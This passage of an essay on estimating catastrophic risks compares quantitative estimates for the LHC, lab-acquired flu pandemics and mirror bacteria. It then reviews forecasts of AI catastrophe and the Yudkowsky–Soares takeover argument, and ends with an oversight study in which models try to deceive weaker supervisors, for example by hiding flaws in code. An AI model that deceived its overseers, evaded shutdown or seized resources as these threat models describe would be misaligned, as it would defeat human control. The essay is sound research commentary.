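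Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be if the safety report's argument were flawed. They supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths, and that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the report's contains a serious error. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it bold to claim this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the last word. But there was a further argument, because stable, uncharged black holes would have to violate several well-tested laws at once, and an error in the astronomy wouldn't affect those laws. This makes a figure well below 0.15 percent reasonable, though nobody can say how far below. Kent had warned in a similar case that the theoretical and astronomical arguments share some assumptions, so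 both may be wrong more often than multiplying their separate chances of error would suggest.

Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two take turns criticising each other. CERN didn't do this. Four of the five members of its 2008 safety group belonged to its own theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, co-wrote the black hole paper the group relied on. When a critic, Rainer Plaga, published objections shortly before the LHC started, Giddings and Mangano answered only some of them. John Ellis, also in the group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". He seems to have meant that the physics was never in doubt. Readers who can't check the physics would have more reason to believe him if CERN had paid someone to try to prove him wrong.

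## Pathogen research: when the base rate is the more alarming

People often cite the outside view to calm a fear, as CERN did when it pointed out that cosmic rays had been harmless for billions of years. In the dispute over making influenza viruses more contagious, the outside view, based on the record of past cases, was the more alarming one. The reassuring estimate was an inside view from a scientist who described his own laboratory's safeguards.

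In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus MC university hospital in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a version of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin did similar work. Both wanted to learn which wild viruses might start a pandemic, but critics pointed out that an infected laboratory worker could start one too. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop for 60 days and resumed only a year later. In October 2014, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US health department paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous, and asked its advisers for a policy.

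### From laboratory infections to a pandemic

Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to quantify the danger. Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a centre for health security in Baltimore. They supported the pause and thought arguments without numbers had resolved nothing.

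They began with accident reports from American laboratories that handle "select agents", a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four infections of people working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so the yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory was

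4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2 percent

A second record, from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, lists three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. Those hours equal about 317 years of full-time work, so the chance of infection was roughly 1 percent per full-time worker per year.

Next they needed the chance that one infected worker would set off a pandemic. A computer simulation of an escaped flu virus put it at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 percent. Using the wider range,

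0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

A laboratory doing this work would therefore have a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Based on the institute's own record, the chance is 0.05 to 0.6 percent for each full-time worker.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die. With seven billion people, that is 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip for 20 million, because only 20 million is consistent with the article's next estimate, an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory does this work.

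Only the accident rate in this calculation is a pure outside view. None of the four infections had spread to anyone else, so Lipsitch and Inglesby used models of influenza to estimate what would happen after an accident. They noted that their estimate could be too high because most such work is done in laboratories with better equipment than level 3 requires, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It could be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at levels 2 and 4, whose infections they had not counted, and because some countries have laxer standards.

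### One infection in a million years

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures ignored the precautions that his laboratory takes. He noted that none of the infections in the American reports involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents over the seven years, making 70,000 person-years, so he put the risk for virus work at less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each safeguard:

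| Step | Yearly chance of infection per person |
|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs: divide by 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vaccination, 65 percent effective: multiply by 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Antiviral drug after any exposure, 80 percent effective: multiply by 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the chance that any of them would catch the virus was at most one in a million a year, which Fouchier described as less than one infection every million years.

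He estimated the chance of onward spread in the same way, starting from the range of 5 to 60 percent. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and by another 100 because a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person instead of about 100. He then halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people, leaving a chance of between 2.5 in a million and 3 in 100,000. He multiplied the two parts and expected an infection that spread to happen less than once in 33 billion years. He called this negligible because the Earth is only about five billion years old.

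| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an infection in one laboratory | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Yearly chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | At most 3 in 100 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. A factor of 14 comes from reading the accident record differently, and nearly all the rest comes from the safeguards. Three round numbers that Fouchier chose (10, 100 and 100) account for a factor of 100,000. He admitted that nobody had measured how well each precaution works, but called his figures conservative.

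### Does the general record fit a special laboratory?

Fouchier wrote that each laboratory is unique, and the managers in Flyvbjerg's research said the same about their software projects. His claim is more credible than theirs because a sealed cabinet affects one of the causes of infection. He was also right that an average over all laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at the safest ones.

Fouchier's use of the record was much weaker. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, published in the same journal, Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he had dropped the bacterial infections from the count but kept the years that laboratories spent working on bacteria. They knew of no evidence that people who work with bacteria have more accidents. Zero infections in n years also doesn't show that the rate is below 1/n. The usual upper bound is 3/n, which is 0.15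 percent for 2,044 laboratory-years. That is hardly lower than the 0.2 percent Fouchier wanted to replace, and the right bound would be higher because it would count only the years of work with viruses at level 3.

Counting people instead of laboratories made the risk look smaller again. Fouchier's 70,000 person-years covered everyone with permission to handle the agents, however rarely they entered the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the record based on hours worked, which gives a rate of 1 percent a year, about 700 times Fouchier's starting rate.

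Whether flu research has a clean record depends on how far back the forecaster looks. In response to Lipsitch and Galvani's *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Fouchier said that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani answered in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* with the H1N1 flu of 1977. The virus appeared to have been frozen since the 1950s, and they considered a laboratory accident the most likely explanation. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, when containment was poor and researchers were testing flu strains on people, so the case can't show that a virus escaped from a modern level 3 laboratory. That's true, but a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident or one of those tests would still have been started by research. COVID-19, which came five years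 after this exchange, doesn't settle the question either, because people still dispute whether it began in a laboratory.

### Safeguards that fail together

Fouchier's multiplication is valid only if each safeguard still works when the others have failed. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they thought it was harmless. They believed that samples of anthrax and Ebola were no longer infectious, and they didn't know that a flu sample contained H5N1. The people who received such material had no reason to seal it in a cabinet, get vaccinated against it or go into quarantine, so one mistake bypassed all these safeguards.

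Even a small share of accidents like these would overwhelm Fouchier's estimate. Suppose the general rate of 0.2 percent a year is right, that only 1 in 100 infections happens in this way, and that his safeguards prevent all the others. The yearly chance of an infection would then be

0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002

This is 1 in 50,000, or 20 times his figure. Improving the cabinets or the vaccine wouldn't reduce it. Fouchier later answered that the CDC incidents had infected nobody, so he didn't see how they affected his calculation. The incidents show a route to infection that he had left out, though they don't give a rate.

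Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused him of counting some safeguards twice. Many of the workers in the accident record had been vaccinated and would have received prompt treatment, so the 0.2 percent already reflects much of that protection. They thought vaccination and antiviral drugs would make an infected worker about five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most recorded laboratory infections investigators never found a direct cause.

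Under-reporting affects both estimates, because both start from the same reports. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test workers' blood for signs of infection, and an earlier review had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for poor reporting. The true accident rate is therefore higher than the recorded one, though nobody knows by how much. The unreported infections are probably milder, but they can still spread.

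Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakened the case for his own research. He had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If it was poorly adapted to people, the experiment was safer, but it also revealed less about which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, which they still thought exceptionally high, and health officials who relied on the experiments would be focusing on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier answered that animal experiments can teach scientists the basics of how viruses spread, even if they have to check each result before applying it to people.

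### Thirty laboratories for ten years

A risk that looks small for one laboratory grows when many laboratories do the same work. In April 2015 Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, worked out by how much. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, wanted the chance of at least one escape, meaning an infection that gets out of the laboratory and into the community. If each laboratory has a yearly chance P of an escape, it avoids one with probability 1 − P. For n laboratories to avoid one for y years, this has to happen ny times, so the chance of at least one escape is

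E = 1 − (1 − P)^(ny)

Klotz used a period of ten years and supposed that 30 laboratories might take part, twice the number affected by the American funding pause.

| Yearly chance of an escape (P) | One laboratory | Thirty laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002, from the accident reports | 2% | 45% |
| 0.0002, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.000001, from Fouchier | 0.001% | 0.03% |

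The 45 percent is the chance of an escape, not a pandemic. Klotz put the chance that an escape causes a pandemic at 10 percent, and the deaths from such a pandemic at 140 million. Even with Fouchier's P, he calculated 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years, or 14 a year for each laboratory. He argued that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year. The same calculation with the first row's P gives more than six million expected deaths.

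This wasn't a fair test of Fouchier's view, because Klotz accepted Fouchier's chance of infection but not his chance of spread, which was about 10,000 times lower than 10 percent. Fouchier complained about this in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. With both of his figures, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over ten years is less than one death. He also said that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous safety practices. If there were six, the 45 percent would fall to 11 percent, so the number of laboratories matters much less than the disagreement over P.

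Klotz also asked what "once every million years" means. If the risk is a constant one in a million each year, the chance of at least one infection within a million years is 63 percent. Fouchier said he hoped to finish his experiments sooner than that, so he seems to have misread this as a claim that they would go on for a million years.

### What the letters settled

Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that extra precautions should lower the estimate for a laboratory that uses them, but wanted impartial assessors to decide by how much. Both sides had reasons to want a particular answer, since Fouchier did the research and the other two had campaigned to stop it.

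The exchange showed that the general record is a better place to start than a list of precautions, though it didn't establish the risk. Fouchier's estimate depends on a long chain of untested numbers, and Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that any mistake in the chain could matter more than the tiny probability at its end, which is the problem of model error. If we lower the recorded rate tenfold for good safety, as Klotz did in his middle row, a laboratory has a 1 in 5,000 chance of an infection each year. With the original range for spread, its yearly chance of starting a pandemic is between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 8,000. The tenfold reduction is also a guess, but the resulting estimate still allows for accidents that nobody planned for.

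Better data would have narrowed the gap. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its incidents by biosafety level, so that analysts could divide level 3 infections by years of level 3 work. No such figures were public at the time.

To decide whether to allow the experiments, a government would have to weigh their benefits as well as the accident rate. Fouchier argued that nature has produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years and that his research might help prevent the next one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already argued in 2014 that the same money could pay for safer research, so only benefits that nothing else could provide should count in favour of the experiments.

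### The rules in 2026

The US health department lifted its pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals one by one. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticizes the department for having approved new experiments by January 2019 without telling the public.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, goes much further and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other changes, if the result could seriously damage society. Research that might fall under the ban can go ahead if an independent body finds that it does not. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news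 report from the University of Minnesota, says that the policy should take effect in mid-November. An earlier suspension of funding stays in force until then.

The ban depends on what an experiment would produce, not on an accident rate. For borderline cases, the test is whether experts would expect a dangerous result with more than a trivial likelihood. A scientist therefore can't get federal money for banned work by showing that her laboratory is safe. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are too broad, that the line between banned and reviewable work is unclear, and that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

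The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has separately drafted a policy that could reduce under-reporting. The draft, which NIH (2026) summarised in August, would require NIH-funded institutions to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. NIH's current rules cover only research with engineered or synthetic genetic material, while the draft would also cover natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites responses until 19 October. Fuller reports would improve the count of accidents, but calculating an accident rate also requires counting the years in which laboratories did the same work without an accident.

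### Mirror bacteria

Nobody could make a similar calculation for mirror bacteria, because none exist. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed it was safe.

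The argument about mirror bacteria relied entirely on mechanisms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. If so, the bacteria could grow, spread far from where they started and be very hard to stop, which are the conditions for a global catastrophe. Laplace's rule doesn't help, because it gives a probability of 50 percent to any event when there are no past cases.

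The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since it couldn't digest much of what ordinary bacteria live on. Adamala and her colleagues thought it could find enough to survive, but nobody has made one to test this. Researchers can check parts of the argument without making the organism, for example by testing how immune cells react to mirror-image proteins. Records of laboratory accidents also help in estimating the risk of escape, because a mirror bacterium could get out through the same kinds of mistake as a flu virus.

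The warning is more persuasive because Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up. Some chemists worried that the warning would hold back research on mirror-image molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting drugs. It didn't call for a ban on such molecules, but some of the research on them would also bring a mirror cell closer, so much of the remaining disagreement is about where to stop.

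The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy lists creating mirror organisms as an example of dangerous gain-of-function research, so it falls under the same funding ban as the flu experiments. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, though officials are considering further rules for that. In 2024 Adamala and her colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so this part of the ban gives up little for now, while the part on flu viruses stops experiments that laboratories already know how to do.

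## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Forecasters who ask whether AI could cause a global catastrophe have no shared list of past cases to start from, as Fouchier and his critics had with laboratory infections. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers looking for a trend in the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths to show a good trend, and the resulting estimate would probably be a very low chance of extinction. It would also describe only today's AI, while people are worried about systems that nobody has built yet. Forecasters therefore reason from how such systems might work or from the history of other things, and their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

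### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

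These are the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). A reader quoted the nuclear figures in a comment on it. The AI figures come from a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024).

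According to the institute, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which a theory about AI alone can't explain. Some people may be more inclined than others to believe that the world could end, or to trust an argument about how it might.

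The choice of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51 percent, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters), and one reader suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but the tournament included no test of this.

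Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument with prize money on offer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because no result would soon show whether they were right. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks that only far more capable AI will be dangerous would make similar forecasts.

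### Eight weeks of argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation, that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them while considering a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The institute expected the concerned participants to put it above 10 percent. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested some of the concerned group.

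For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

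The study found that the two groups still disagreed at the end, even though each could by then summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against Alexander's explanation. The size of the gap isn't informative, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

Participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Will it, or a group like it, conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory? A sceptic whom the study calls Blake put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9 percent. This is how each expected to react:

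| | Chance of such a finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If METR reports such a finding, Yael and Blake will be about 30 percentage points apart, and if it doesn't, about 19. If the finding has a 22 percent chance, a compromise between their forecasts, the gap of 22.7 points should shrink by only about one point on average. Almost all the movement comes from Yael, who would become a little less worried if years went by without the finding. Blake would hardly react either way. The median sceptic would react more, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but thought the finding had only a 1 percent chance.

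The two groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being.

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are medians, so they don't add up.) Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Several of the sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one said that a 1 percent risk was a high risk.

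### Both groups used both views

The disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics was partly one between the inside view and the outside view. A concerned participant called Wesley said that reference classes are less useful for AI than they usually are, and preferred to argue about AI itself. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

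But the concerned group also had a reference class. They argued that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. One of them lowered a forecast after learning more about how often this had happened. Blake replied that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody tries to exterminate every cockroach on Earth. To judge whether humans would be more like the large mammals or the cockroaches, a forecaster has to ask what an AI would want from us or from the places we live in, and that requires an inside view.

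The sceptics, for their part, relied heavily on mechanisms. They argued that an AI would need robots far better than today's to kill everyone, and that businesses take years to adopt new machines. Many of them listed the events that would have to happen before humanity died out and multiplied the probabilities. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that the other side did the same thing in reverse:

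P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D)

P(survival) = P(W) × P(X) × P(Y) × P(Z)

In the first line, A to D are things that must go wrong for extinction to happen, such as AI becoming powerful enough or acquiring dangerous goals. In the second, W to Z are things that must go right to prevent it, such as researchers learning to control AI's goals in time. If every term is one half, the first line gives a 6 percent chance of extinction and the second gives 94 percent. Both are inside views, but they assume different default outcomes. A list of steps can't show which assumption is right, because whoever writes the list has already chosen the default.

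The two groups also differed in whose judgment they trusted. The median concerned participant would cut a forecast of 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast. The sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters changed their minds.

The difference between inside and outside views therefore explains only part of the gap. The sceptics relied more on how slowly things usually change, which matters for a forecast with a deadline. Some of them also said AI would take longer than expected for the same reasons that other projects run late. This is a proper use of the planning fallacy, which is to correct an expected date. If AI were delayed past 2100, the sceptics would be right about the study's question, but the delay would not make the AI any safer when it arrived.

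### Early answers

The tournament included short-term questions so that the institute could later see whose forecasts were better. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

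| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. People who discounted AI because they expected technology to run late adjusted in the wrong direction in this case. The planning fallacy concerns people's forecasts of their own projects, so it doesn't imply that outsiders' forecasts of somebody else's project are also too early.

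The experts' advantage disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

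Neither result shows whose forecasts of extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This is to be expected, because the most and least worried participants had mostly agreed about the next few years, and when two theories make the same prediction, its success can't favour one of them.

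Accuracy on ordinary questions may make the wrong method for forecasting catastrophes look good. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. The no-change rule would also have been right about human extinction every year so far, but it would miss an extinction if one came.

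In 2026 the institute asked its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, according to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute also says that recent test results suggest the median expert is still underestimating progress. The superforecasters in this panel no longer expect AGI later than the experts do. Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree completely about whether anyone will survive it.

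### The argument from how AI works

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hardly use base rates in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do.
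2. An AI trained to behave well may end up wanting something else. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar meant energy, and people invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. Whatever it wants, a superintelligence could use the matter and energy that people need to live, and would have reason to stop them interfering.
4. It would win. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be sure of losing.

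This is a mechanism-based forecast, so a critic can attack a particular step, as with Freitas's account of self-replicating machines. Unlike his account, it has almost no numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on past cases, comparing the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers have often failed because they couldn't fix a mistake in time.

The sceptics in the institute's study had already attacked most of these steps. On the third step, Gus said that a thinking machine could have any number of aims, from benevolence to hatred, and put the chance that it would seek our extinction at 15 percent. Others said that an AI trained on human writing would probably pick up human values, and that deception and violence take effort and invite retaliation. Concerned participants answered that a system can imitate human behaviour without having the thoughts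 behind it, and that an AI needn't hate people to use up what they live on. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about humans, who didn't need to hate other species to use up what those species lived on.

The fourth step depends on one AI getting far ahead of everything else. Stella, who was in the concerned group, listed gradual progress among the best arguments for the sceptics. If progress is gradual, many AIs of similar ability would exist at the same time, and those with something to lose might protect the existing order against a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people will still get only one attempt when AI first becomes able to overpower them, because lessons from weaker systems may not apply.

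I find the first two steps much more convincing than the certainty of the title. Showing that developers can't choose an AI's goals exactly doesn't show that nearly all the goals they might produce by accident are deadly. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all four being true at 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is terrifying but far from the certainty of "everyone dies".

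### The argument from earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. An invention has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners who replaced the steam engine with one big motor gained little until they redesigned the factory around many small ones.

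Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse and unemployment from AI, and want governments to make society better at withstanding them. But they distinguish an AI's abilities from its power to act on the world, which people grant slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. In their view, an AI that took its instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would have failed at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

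This argument takes an outside view, but it is better than most arguments from history because it also explains why electricity spread slowly and why the same causes should slow AI. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (Alexander et al., 2025) replies that people are already adopting AI much faster than this argument predicts, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. A second reply is that AI may speed up AI research itself, and a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day it works, before any hospital or ministry adopts it.

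Electricity has a more basic weakness as a reference class for catastrophe, because its history shows how fast a technology spreads but not how much harm it can do. Hanson's growth transitions likewise gave a speed but no rate of disasters. Electric motors also don't act on their own or hide faults from inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that ordinary engineering and supervision can deal with an AI that does these things. They may be right, but their belief comes from their understanding of AI, not from the record of electric motors.

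### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, advise governments not to ask for a probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to estimate it. A forecaster can count past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids whose orbits they know, but no theory covers future machines and the societies that will use them. Or she can give her personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more exact than it is and call "pseudo-quantification" in their subtitle.

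The institute's own results support much of this. Thoughtful people who had studied each other's arguments for weeks still gave forecasts that differed by a factor of more than 100. The final forecasts within the sceptical group alone ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent. If the wording of a question can change the public's estimates by a factor of a million, the decimal places in a person's answer are meaningless.

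Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that strict controls on AI could increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. This seems right to me, but it applies to their policy argument and doesn't address their doubts about estimates of the risk.

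Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have an opinion. A minister deciding whether to let a company train a more powerful AI has to act as if the risk is either small enough or too large. When someone states a probability, other people can at least ask how they arrived at it. The institute could identify which discoveries would change Yael's estimate but not Blake's only because both had written down figures.

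Sometimes the exact figure doesn't matter. One sceptic in the study said that a government should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as it would to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. But people who say "one in a million" do disagree about policy with people who say 1 percent. The essay is most persuasive about this disagreement, because no evidence now available can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

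### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that a race to build AGI ends with people losing control of the Earth. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, proposes this estimate and calls it the "Compton constant". The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, whose figure of three in a million for the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere probably didn't come from a calculation. Tegmark puts the Compton constant above 90 percent.

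"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies one popular plan for keeping control of AI, which is to have a weaker model that people trust supervise a stronger one that they don't. In its experiments, AI models played four games in which one model tries to deceive and another tries to catch it, for example by hiding a flaw in a program. The models were rated the way chess players are, so a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should win about ten times as often as the weaker one. The paper calculates that when the untrusted model leads by 400 points in general ability, supervision would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 percent in the other three.

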